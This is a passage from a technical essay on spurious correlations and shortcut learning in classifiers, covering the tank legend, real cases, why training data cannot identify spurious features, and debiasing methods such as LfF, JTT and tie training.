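# Can a Classifier Detect Its Own Learned Biases? Training on Generated and Filtered Counterfactual Examples

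## What a learned bias is, with a worked example

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several classes, such as labeling a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "healthy". Its developers rarely write the rule by hand. Instead, they collect examples, label each one with the right class, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. The procedure doesn't check why an answer matches, so a model can learn to give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that pneumonia classifiers relied on the metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of the signs of disease.

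The signs of disease are a core feature, a property of the input that makes the label correct. The metal token is a spurious feature, which accompanies the label in the training data but does not make it correct. A learned bias is a trained classifier's reliance on a spurious feature. Many authors call this shortcut learning. Learned bias overlaps only partly with bias in the sense of unfairness, since a classifier can rely on the token without treating anybody unjustly.

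People mostly find learned biases by hand, and often late. One proposal for automating this uses two more models. A generator, which produces new inputs or edits existing ones, makes counterfactual examples, which are inputs altered in one respect and otherwise unchanged (for example, the same X-ray without its token). A discriminator, which has learned to tell real data from generated data, then discards the unconvincing examples, and the classifier trains again on the rest. The procedure is clear, but it is much less clear whether it can work without a person pointing out the token.

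### Why training can settle on the wrong feature

Training drives down a single number. For each example the procedure compares the classifier's output with the label and computes a loss, which is small when the two agree and large when they do not. It averages the loss over the training set, shifts the model's internal weights a little in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the number is

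$$L_{\text{avg}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The formula has no term for which property of $x_i$ produced the answer. If a metal token and a shadow on the lung both predict the label, using either one lowers the loss. Ye and colleagues add that when a spurious feature is strongly correlated with the label, training will favour it if it is the easier one to learn, and backgrounds and textures are often easier to learn than an object's shape. In the experiments in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a spurious feature became easier for a network to learn as it matched the true label more closely.

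### The tank legend and some documented cases

The best-known illustration is a story about tanks. In the usual telling, researchers working for the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. It sorted every photograph correctly, including those held back from training, but did no better than chance on new pictures. Eventually somebody noticed that the photographs with tanks and those without had been taken on different days, one sunny and one cloudy.

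The tank story probably never happened. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions going back to the early 1990s and found that they differ on nearly every detail, including the decade, the army, the number of photographs, and whether the network had picked up on clouds, shadows or an accident in developing the film. None leads to a primary source. The most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about 50 years earlier on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have confirmed this. If the talk was about the early tank-recognition work of Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, as Branwen suspects, Fredkin's suggestion may well have been wrong, because that group was already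 using a processing step that removes absolute brightness.

Real cases exist, though, and one closely resembles the legend. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich on a project to recognise 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held a single class. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, so each class had its own bubbles. The classifier performed surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influenced the output, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich afterwards advised always randomising, even without knowing what one is controlling for.

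A case from 2026 is messier and perhaps more typical. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular collection of real and fake news articles on which classifiers routinely score above 98%. All the real articles came from one newswire, and the word "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of them but in only 0.04% of the fake ones. When Verma removed the agency name, the subject tags and thousands of duplicate articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Even with the thousand most heavily weighted words deleted, it was 0.926. The newswire's house style runs through every sentence, so there is no single cue to remove. On LIAR, an independent collection of fact-checked claims, the same classifiers ranked true and false items at close to chance. The format may explain part of that drop, since LIAR consists of short statements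 rather than articles, but a classifier that had learned to assess truth should have done better.

Sometimes the input contains no plausible core feature. In a study of thousands of knee X-rays led by researchers at Dartmouth Health, models "predicted" with high accuracy whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans, according to a summary from NYU. Avoiding refried beans does not visibly change a knee, so the accuracy had to come from something else in the images.

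### How common the problem is

Branwen thinks that dataset bias is real but that the tank story exaggerates it, partly because common training practices make networks less likely to rely on brightness. Developers often standardise pixel values before training, which removes differences in overall brightness, and they train on randomly lightened, darkened and cropped copies of each picture. Image networks also usually start from weights learned on a million or more varied photographs, where a shortcut that works for one class fails for hundreds of others. More broadly, Branwen argues that if the problem were both serious and common, critics could name plenty of deployed systems that it had ruined, and would not need a fiction from the 1960s. Branwen cites a 2011 experiment by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, in which a car classifier trained on one image collection fell from 57% to 36% on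 another, a large drop but not a complete failure.

The part about brightness is convincing, but the rest looks weaker against later evidence. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained networks to identify which of three large modern collections an image came from. The networks were right 84.7% of the time, where guessing gives 33%, even though larger and more varied collections were supposed to dilute the quirks of any one source. Starting from pretrained weights doesn't reliably protect against bias either. Verma also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, on the news articles. It beat the simple word-counting classifier on familiar topics, but its performance dropped far more when the topics changed.

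Spurious features are common in ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, screened every class and found 322 spurious features in 233 classes. Even a weak correlation can be enough to mislead a model. A bird feeder is clearly visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird photographs and partly visible in another 15%, yet four ImageNet models labelled pictures of a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird". Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Salient ImageNet*, inspected 232 classes and found at least one spurious feature in 93 of them. They had picked many of those classes for unusually high or low accuracy, so the proportion may be different in the rest of ImageNet.

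Counting a model's errors gives a much smaller figure. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 55,911 questions about images, and it got 11,225 wrong. They asked GPT-4o which errors a spurious cue could explain, then had people check its 1,717 candidates. This left 194, under 2% of the errors. GPT-4o's screening may have missed some. More importantly, the count leaves out right answers that a model reached through the wrong feature. On the 124 questions that also passed a test with generated images, all fifteen models in the study did worse than random guessing.

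There is also a statistical argument that harmful cases are rare. Across many benchmarks, models that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data, which would be odd if their success came from spurious features. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, reply that averaging hides the failures. They found coherent subsets of the unfamiliar data, sometimes more than half of it, where the models that did better on familiar data did worse. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes a medical example in which some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at another. The method searches for such subsets, so it will tend to find bad ones, but three quarters of a hospital's patients is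 hard to dismiss as a corner case. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the benchmarks are at fault because many contain no shift that would make a spurious feature harmful.

These figures are compatible because a hummingbird classifier that relies on feeders makes few mistakes as long as its test photographs come from the same sort of gardens as its training photographs. So spurious features look common when researchers search for them directly, but rare when they count mistakes on ordinary tests.

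### A thousand photographs

The legend is still a useful numerical example. Suppose a developer has 500 photographs of tanks, 475 bright and 25 dark, and 500 of empty forest, 25 bright and 475 dark. The label is "tank" or "forest", the core feature is the presence of a tank, and the spurious feature is brightness.

A group is all the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so there are four groups here. The table applies the rule "bright means tank" to each.

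| Group | Photographs | Answer under "bright means tank" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, tank | 475 | tank | 475 (100%) |
| Dark, tank | 25 | forest | 0 (0%) |
| Bright, forest | 25 | tank | 0 (0%) |
| Dark, forest | 475 | forest | 475 (100%) |
| All | 1,000 | | 950 (95%) |

The rule is right 95% of the time and always wrong on two of the four groups. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, is 0%. The rule "a tank means tank" scores 100% on every group. Ye and colleagues write the corresponding loss as a maximum over groups instead of an average over examples:

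$$L_{\text{wg}}(f)=\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\,\big|\,\text{group } g\big].$$

The two failing groups make up a combined 5% of the weight in the average loss. The worst-group loss is the highest loss of any group, however small that group is. But someone has to identify brightness as relevant before anyone can sort the photographs into groups and compute the worst-group loss.

Testing on held-back photographs does not reveal the bias. In a random hundred, about 95 will follow the same pattern, so the brightness rule will score about 95% on them too. It would score 50% in a place where tanks are as likely to appear in dark pictures as in bright ones. A large network might also memorise the 50 exceptions and use brightness for the rest. It would then score perfectly on the training photographs but still classify a new dark photograph of a tank as forest.

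In the extreme version, the training data contain 500 bright tanks, 500 dark forests and no exceptions. Both rules then score 100%, so the training data cannot determine which one is right. The other two groups, dark tanks and bright forests, are empty, so nobody can measure accuracy on them.

Some definitions of "spurious" are stricter. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (November 2026) calls a feature spurious if it adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides during training, but adds none once the model is in use. Brightness in the tank photographs would not count, because the presence of a tank already determines the label. This definition suits problems where the core feature leaves some doubt about the label. For photographs, the looser definition, a property that goes with the label without making it correct, works better.

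The example also shows what a generator would have to do. Take a dark forest photograph and brighten it. A classifier that relies on brightness switches its answer from "forest" to "tank", although no tank has appeared. That edit is a false counterfactual, because it flips the prediction by changing only a spurious feature. A true counterfactual flips the prediction by changing the core feature, for instance by adding a tank among the trees. (With a classifier that uses nothing but brightness, adding the tank would flip nothing.)

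The brightened photograph is useful for training if it keeps the label "forest". The teacher is whatever assigns that label, which can be a person, another model or a rule. If the biased classifier is its own teacher, it will label the photograph "tank". A label that a model assigns and a developer then treats as correct is called a pseudo-label, and training a model on its own pseudo-labels is called self-training. Here, self-training would reinforce the original mistake by adding another example of it.

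### What "detecting a bias" can mean

A claim that a system has detected its own bias may refer to any of three achievements, some much harder than others.

It may mean noticing that the data fit several rules. A person can do this before training anything, by looking through the extreme version of the photographs and seeing that no dark picture contains a tank. This is useful to know, but it is not enough to predict which rule a particular classifier will follow.

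It is harder to find which feature a trained classifier uses. One way is to darken the tank photographs and see whether the answers change. Yang and colleagues did something similar with generated pictures. A person holding an umbrella in sunshine may lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy, so they compared accuracy on sunny scenes with and without the umbrella. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, removed the printed identification codes from the test pages. Every model trained on the collection became less accurate, while four general-purpose models not trained on it improved slightly. The trained models had evidently been using the codes.

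Judging whether the feature is spurious is a separate step that requires a person. Dietterich's saliency map highlighted bubbles, but someone who knew the project's purpose had to recognize that this was a problem. The ImageNet studies also used software to find features and people to judge them. Singla and Feizi used software to pick out the internal features that contributed most to each class and highlight them in images. They then asked five paid workers per feature whether the highlighted area was part of the object, a separate object or the background. Neuhaus and colleagues, who note that spurious features are difficult to define properly, had one researcher inspect all the classes in about 13 hours and a second check the verdicts.

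Even people with the relevant knowledge can disagree about whether a classifier has learned a bias. Doctors sometimes mark suspicious moles with purple ink, and Branwen discusses a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues in which the ink made a commercial skin-cancer classifier more likely to answer "malignant". This resembles the bubbles, but the ink also reflects a doctor's concern, which is real evidence about the mole. The classifier may be right to use it in a clinic where doctors mark moles the same way. To settle the question, Branwen suggests running the classifier in several hospitals and following up every patient to learn which moles were cancer.

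## Why the training data cannot show which feature is spurious

Following up patients provides information that photographs of moles do not contain. Nobody can tell core features from spurious ones without this kind of outside information. The reason is easiest to see in the extreme version of the tank example, which has 500 bright photographs of tanks, 500 dark photographs of forests and no exceptions.

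### Two worlds with the same photographs

Suppose that in one world, the tank world, an army wants to find tanks and labels a photograph 1 if it contains one and 0 otherwise. In another, the brightness world, an archive wants to sort photographs by exposure and labels a photograph 1 if it is bright and 0 otherwise. Both label accurately, and by chance both have the same 1,000 photographs, each either a bright picture of a tank or a dark picture of a forest without one. The tank pictures get a 1 in both worlds and the forest pictures get a 0, so the two training sets are identical.

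Classifiers trained in the two worlds with the same procedure and random seed will also be identical. A program that tries to name the spurious feature from the data and the classifier therefore receives the same input in both worlds and returns the same answer. If it answers "brightness", it is right in the tank world but wrong in the brightness world, and the reverse is true if it answers "tanks".

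Choosing at random doesn't help. If the program answers "brightness" with probability $p$ and "tanks" otherwise, it is right with probability $p$ in the tank world and $1-p$ in the brightness world. Since

$$\min(p,\,1-p)\le \tfrac{1}{2},$$

there is always a world in which it does no better than a coin toss. It could also decline to answer, but then it detects nothing.

The argument depends only on the data the program receives, so it holds however capable the program is, even if the program is the classifier itself. A program could still identify which feature the classifier uses, but not which rule people wanted.

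*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) gives an example with text. Three favourable film reviews end in an exclamation mark and three unfavourable ones do not. The rules "ends in an exclamation mark" and "recommends the film" both classify all six correctly, but they give different labels to "Complete waste of two hours of my time!" A human reader can easily pick the right rule, but only because they already know what reviews are for.

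### Confidence and held-out tests

The classifier's confidence cannot show which feature is spurious, because the classifiers in the two worlds are identical and give the same confidence. A classifier that relies on brightness may call a bright forest a tank with 99% confidence, because the picture lies far on the bright side of its learned boundary. High confidence therefore doesn't show that the boundary is in the right place.

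A held-out test set from the same source can't show which feature is spurious either, however large it is, because it also contains only bright images of tanks and dark images of forests.

Measuring how strongly each feature is associated with the label does not help either. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured this association with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In MM-IMDb, a collection of films labelled by genre, some features of appearance and surroundings carried more information about the genre than several core features did. In RAVDESS, which contains recordings of acted emotions, superficial visual features were about as informative as facial expressions.

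### Fifty exceptions and some wrong labels

In the milder version, the 50 exceptions (dark tanks and bright forests) fit only the tank rule. If every label is correct, these exceptions show that the tank rule is the right one.

The assumption that the labels are correct comes from outside the data. The training set would be the same if the labellers had been labelling brightness and made 50 mistakes, all of them on dark tanks and bright forests. This would be a strange coincidence if the mistakes were random, but less strange if tanks tended to distract the labellers.

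Suppose instead that 10% of the recorded labels in the tank world are wrong. What happens next depends on where the errors come from. If the labellers slip at random, regardless of brightness, the brightness rule matches the recorded label in

$$0.95\times 0.90+0.05\times 0.10=0.86$$

of cases, while the tank rule matches it in 90%. Random slips narrow the tank rule's lead, but can't reverse it unless at least half the labels are wrong.

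Labeling errors often have a cause, though. A clerk might label whole rolls of film from the day's schedule without looking at the pictures. If tanks were scheduled for a sunny day, the clerk would also label that day's frames of empty forest "tank". The recorded label would then match the brightness of the picture more closely than the presence of a tank. The last row of the table uses an assumed 95% match between brightness and the recorded label.

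| Recorded labels | Tank rule matches | Brightness rule matches |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 95% |
| 10% wrong, at random | 90% | 86% |
| 10% wrong, following the day | 90% | 95% |

If the tank and the brightness mismatch the recorded label independently of each other, they predict different labels in 140 of the 1,000 photographs. The recorded label matches the brightness prediction in 95 of these and the tank prediction in 45. The classifier that is most accurate on the recorded labels therefore follows brightness whenever the two disagree.

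*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a test of this kind, called Colored MNIST, built from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The label indicates whether the digit is below five, but the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each digit red or green to match the resulting label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in another. A digit's shape matches its label only 75% of the time, so a classifier trained in the ordinary way tends to rely on colour. In the test set, the colour matches the label only 10% of the time.

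A better training procedure wouldn't fix this. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) notes, citing earlier work, that when core features are noisy, even the best possible model must use the spurious feature to reach the highest accuracy.

### When the data settle the question and training does not

With no exceptions, or with the clerk's labels, the data give even a perfect learner no reason to prefer the tank rule. With 50 exceptions and clean labels, the data do single out the tank rule, but training may still settle on brightness because it is easier to learn.

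Two theorems describe how this happens in simplified networks. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a network that receives a core feature and a spurious one, where the weight on the spurious feature grows much faster during training. After a certain number of steps, the network has learned the spurious feature, while its weight on the core feature has barely moved from its random starting value. Its accuracy then equals the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label, which would be 95% in the tank example.

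*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for the spurious feature to be learned faster early in training:

$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha-1)>\beta^{c}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label, and $\beta^{s}$ and $\beta^{c}$ are the strengths of the spurious and core signals. With $\alpha=0.95$, brightness gets ahead if its signal is more than about 1.11 times as strong as the tank's. This condition is easy to meet, because brightness affects every pixel and a tank may cover only a few.

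A system can find exceptions only if they are in the training data. When they are, it can look for them, for instance by studying the examples that its classifier gets wrong.

### The general result

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that the difficulty in the tank story is general. They consider data pooled from several sources, such as different hospitals, without a record of which source each example came from. Core features directly cause the label, so their relation to it is the same in every source, while a spurious feature's relation to the label can vary.

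Their example has two features, each with value 0 or 1. In one world, feature 1 is core and matches the label 75% of the time in both sources, while feature 2 is spurious and matches it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. In another world, feature 2 is core and matches the label 85% of the time in both sources, while feature 1 is spurious and matches it 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other. When the two sources are mixed equally, both worlds produce exactly the same data. In each world, both features match the label in 63.75% of examples, only feature 1 does in 11.25%, only feature 2 in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%.

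The theorem says that something like this is always possible. For any such mixture containing a spurious feature, a different causal process could have produced the same data with at least one spurious feature in the role of a core one. The proof swaps the order in which things happen. In reality, the core features $X_v$ come first and determine the label $Y$, apart from some random noise. The rival process draws the spurious features $X_s$ first, then a label to go with them, then core features to go with both. The rules of probability guarantee that

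$$P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s)=P(X_v,X_s,Y),$$

so the results are indistinguishable.

The theorem assumes that the learner has only inputs and labels and no other reason to reject the rival process. Methods that succeed without further information must therefore make an assumption, such as that the feature learned first is spurious. Lin and colleagues tested several of them on Colored MNIST and on a reversed version in which colour is the core feature and shape is spurious. EIIL infers the sources from an initial biased model's mistakes, and LfF gives extra weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong, whereas IRM, the method from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, requires the true sources.

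| Method | Knows the sources | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL does well when colour is the spurious feature but not when it is the core feature. Only IRM does reasonably well in both cases. Knowing the sources makes it possible to identify the spurious feature, but a given method may still fail to do so. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) tested a similar reversal and found failures in the practical version of IRM that were clearest when colour was core.

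Lin and colleagues also worked out what extra information would be enough. Suppose each example comes with some additional fact $Z$, such as the date or place of a photograph, and let $\rho(Z)$ be a way of sorting examples into groups using it. Writing $H(Y\mid X)$ for the uncertainty that remains about $Y$ once $X$ is known, their method requires

$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every grouping }\rho,$$

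and, for each spurious feature $X_s^k$,

$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C>0\quad\text{for some grouping }\rho.$$

In the tank example, $Z$ could be the date. The first condition is that once we know whether there is a tank, knowing the date doesn't help predict the label. The second is that we can group the dates so that brightness predicts the label differently in different groups. If either condition fails, the method can choose the wrong features.

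The proof also assumes that the model is flexible enough, that each feature adds some information of its own, and that adding one feature can't hide the instability of another. This last assumption fails if the core feature predicts the label perfectly, because no uncertainty about the label remains for brightness to affect. In the extreme version of the photographs, the date is useless anyway because brightness matches the label every day.

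Lin and colleagues show that a classifier cannot make up for missing dates by sorting its own training examples into groups if the grouping encodes the inputs and labels themselves, because the first condition then fails. They count EIIL as an instance. The grouping needs additional information. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, they trained classifiers to recognise smiling where smiling was correlated with gender. Ordinary training, which did not use gender labels, had a worst-case test accuracy of 47.6%. Their method, also without gender labels, matched that with one other annotation, such as whether the person looked young, and reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which used gender labels, reached 75.0%.

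### What can break the tie

Several kinds of information can separate the tank world from the brightness world, or at least help somebody to do so.

- Labelled photographs from several sources, if brightness goes with the label more closely in some than in others. Splitting one collection at random doesn't count, because the correlation will be the same in both halves.
- Unlabelled photographs from a place where the correlation is weaker. These show that the two rules disagree and on which pictures, and some methods search for such disagreements or retrain on the classifier's own answers. Without a further assumption they don't show which rule is right, since the same unlabelled pictures could exist in both worlds.
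- A few labels for dark tanks or bright forests. One correct label is enough to choose between the two rules. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of five will be wrong less than 1% of the time. The hard part is knowing which pictures to ask about.
- Knowledge from pretraining, which lets a model guess what a label called "tank" probably means. He He describes experiments in which GPT-3 saw example sentences where a superficial cue, such as punctuation, perfectly predicted the label. GPT-3 tended to follow the cue, but less so when the labels were "Positive" and "Negative" than when they were 1 and 0.
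- A person who knows what the classifier is for.

Pretraining is the most interesting of these for a system meant to find its own biases, because it requires no new data or human input.

### Larger and pretrained models

Increasing a model's size alone can make it rely more on spurious features, although many people expect larger models trained on more text and images to avoid the problem. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) simulated data in which the spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time and the core feature was much noisier. Models with more parameters than they needed to fit the data relied on the spurious feature and memorised the exceptions.

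Pretraining has a better record. The researcher He He compares models on HANS, a test set in which two sentences share most of their words but one may not follow from the other. ESIM, which is not pretrained, scored 49.1%, and the large pretrained model RoBERTa-large scored 77.1%. On PAWS, a comparable test for paraphrases, the gain was negligible, from 38.9% to 39.5%. The gain on HANS depended on exceptions in the training data, which contained 727 pairs that shared words without one sentence following from the other. When researchers removed such pairs, the pretrained models no longer generalised to the test. Pretraining had helped the models learn from rare exceptions, which addresses the second problem but not the first.

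A pretrained model can also have learned a feature and still not use it to classify. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned the small language model Qwen3-1.7B to separate Spanish code from English prose, using the uninformative labels X and Y. When they then gave it Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language rather than by whether they were code or prose. The training texts gave no basis for calling this right or wrong, because both rules fitted them equally well.

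The researchers repeated the experiment with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, combining each pair in both possible ways, which made 1,326 contests. They could give each feature a strength, like a chess rating, and predict the winner from the difference. When they left a pair out of the calculation, they could still predict its winner from the ratings 92.4% of the time. Language was among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to catch lies could easily learn something else that the lies in its training data had in common. These weak features were stronger in the larger Qwen3.6-27B, but only harmfulness was much stronger.

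These results fit the two-worlds argument well. The model favours features in a stable order that doesn't depend on which one was intended. Naming the intended feature in the prompt, though, moved fine-tuning towards it in the large majority of cases. In the larger model this worked even for lying. It hardly worked for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. So pretrained knowledge can help determine which feature a model learns when the training data can't, but it helps to tell the model what the task is.

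Counterexamples also helped, and their effect depended on their number, not their share of the training set. When the researchers added a third group of texts, labelled according to the weaker feature, the classifier got the missing fourth group right in 69% of cases, but it failed consistently when the other feature was much stronger. All these findings call for some caution because AI tools did most of the work without a detailed code review. The researcher who wrote it up estimated about an 80% chance that the overall story is correct.

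### More data and tied pairs

Collecting more data of the same kind can't help in the extreme version, because a million bright tanks and dark forests fit both rules as well as a thousand do. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for data that do contain exceptions. The paper studies preference learning, in which a model learns which response in each pair people preferred. In the simplified case it analyses, this amounts to fitting a linear classifier to the differences between the two responses' features.

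Let $\mu$ be the average difference between preferred and rejected responses, and let $\Sigma$ be the matrix that records how large the differences are and how they vary together. With unlimited data, training changes the model's weights by approximately the $\tilde\theta$ that solves

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu,$$

where $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. In general the solution gives some weight to a spurious feature, such as length, if preferred responses have more of it on average or if it is correlated with a core feature. The number of examples $n$ does not appear in the equation. More data shrink the random error around the solution, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the spurious weight is part of the solution itself. The proof assumes that the features are fixed and that the differences in score stay small, which need not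 hold for a large network.

The same pattern appeared in a small neural network. Its accuracy on pairs where the spurious correlation was reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in their spurious features. They pick the winner of each tie at random. A model that prefers longer responses, for example, will then be wrong on about half the ties, and its loss on them is lowest when it scores both responses equally. The equivalent for the tanks would be a photograph and a darkened copy, with an instruction to treat them the same. In the linear case, if a quarter of the training pairs are ties and their spurious features vary five times as much as those in ordinary pairs, the spurious weight falls to at most 37.5% of its previous size.

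When ties made up a quarter of the training data, the neural network's accuracy on reversed pairs rose to about 70%. The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while building age and lobby size were only correlated with quality. Ordinary training gave 92% accuracy on familiar data and 64% when the correlations were reversed. Adding ties raised accuracy on the reversed data to 87% and left accuracy on familiar data unchanged. These tasks are artificial and the researchers planted the correlations, so real preference data may be harder.

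Ties need not target a known spurious feature, because training on them reduces the weight of any feature that differs between two equally good responses. A model's own scores can be used to find the most useful ties. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) chose the ties on which a trained model's scores differed most. On a similar hotel task with reversed correlations, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 of these ties and 74.6% with 500 random ties.

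This is close to a model finding its own bias, but somebody first has to establish that the responses are equally good. *Selective Tie Learning* starts from an existing pool of ties and leaves open how to build a reliable one. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the original paper, a reader raised the case of a judge who can only assess how good a response looks after careful inspection. The reply conceded that tie training can't take a model beyond what such a judge can assess.

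## Signs of bias in a classifier's errors, disagreements and internal features

The training data alone cannot show which feature is spurious, so a detector that hasn't been told about brightness has to rely on an assumption. Some methods assume that classifiers learn spurious features quickly, others that the correlation will not hold in new photographs. Researchers often say these methods need no group labels, which record the spurious feature as well as the class. But many researchers used such labels to choose a method's settings, and the results can be very different without them.

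### Learning from a biased model's mistakes

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained one network to name handwritten digits and another to name their colour, using images in which colour matched the digit 99% of the time. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, the digit network scored 50.3%, against 96.4% after training on unbiased images. The colour network scored 99.97%, almost the same as after unbiased training. The correlation did harm only when the spurious feature was easier to learn than the intended one. In those cases, the loss on examples that fitted the correlation quickly fell to near zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell later.

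Their method, LfF, trains two networks side by side on the same labelled examples. The first is biased on purpose. Its loss is

$$\text{GCE}=\frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the recorded label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, $-\log p_y$, this multiplies each example's influence on the weights by $p_y^{\,q}$, so the examples that the network already gets right count for more. The second network uses the usual loss, written CE, but weights each example by

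$$W(x)=\frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\text{CE}(f_D(x),y)},$$

where $f_B$ is the biased network and $f_D$ the second one.

Suppose the biased network gives a dark photograph of a tank a 5% probability of "tank" and a bright one 99%, while the second network gives both 50%. The biased network's losses are then 3.00 and 0.01, and the second network's loss is 0.69 on each. The dark photograph gets a weight of 0.81 and the bright one 0.014, so one dark photograph counts as much as 57 bright ones. On the coloured digits, where 99.5% of training images followed the correlation, LfF raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 35.3% to 63.4%.

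Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, simplified the idea. Their method, JTT, trains an ordinary classifier for a limited number of passes through the data and collects the set $E$ of training examples that it gets wrong. It then trains a new classifier with each of those examples counted $\lambda$ times:

$$L=\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(f(x),y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(f(x),y).$$

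In the milder version of the tank data, 950 photographs fit the rule "bright means tank" and 50 do not. If the first classifier has learned exactly that rule, $E$ consists of the 25 dark tanks and the 25 bright forests. With $\lambda=19$, each of the four groups has a total weight of 475. The brightness rule is then wrong on half of the total weight instead of 5%, and the tank rule is still wrong on none of it. JTT's first stage only lists the misclassified photographs, so somebody would have to look through them to notice that brightness explains the errors.

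The usual tests are Waterbirds, where most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people are men. JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Group DRO, which uses the group label of every training example to minimise the worst-group loss, reached 91.4% and 88.9%.

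However, the error set also included many examples that follow the correlation. On Waterbirds, it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the worst group, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. Waterbirds on water, which follow the correlation, were 2.4 times as common in the error set as in the training data. They are about 22% of the training data, so they must have made up roughly half of the error set. Liu and colleagues suggest that they were included because waterbirds are rare overall. When the researchers removed them from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%, so some of JTT's benefit came from correcting the class imbalance rather than from finding the bias.

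### No exceptions, or wrong labels

Neither method can help in the extreme version of the tank data. A fully trained first classifier makes no mistakes there, so $E$ is empty and JTT becomes ordinary training. If training stops earlier, $E$ contains whatever the network was slow to learn, such as tanks in middling light, and repeating these examples only teaches the network to separate bright from dark more precisely. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) tested a similar case by joining each handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, with the digit always matching the vehicle. JTT did no better than guessing on new combinations, and neither did group DRO, because two of its groups were empty.

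Wrong labels cause a different problem. Nam and colleagues compare the late learning of exceptions to earlier findings that networks also learn randomly mislabelled examples late. Suppose that 10% of the labels in the tank data are wrong at random. The brightness rule then contradicts the recorded label on 140 photographs, of which 45 are correctly labelled exceptions and 95 are ordinary photographs with wrong labels. JTT repeats all 140. The table gives the total weight of each rule's mistakes.

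| Rule | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=6$ | $\lambda=19$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tank means tank | 100 | 575 | 1,810 |
| Bright means tank | 140 | 840 | 2,660 |
| Dark means tank | 860 | 860 | 860 |

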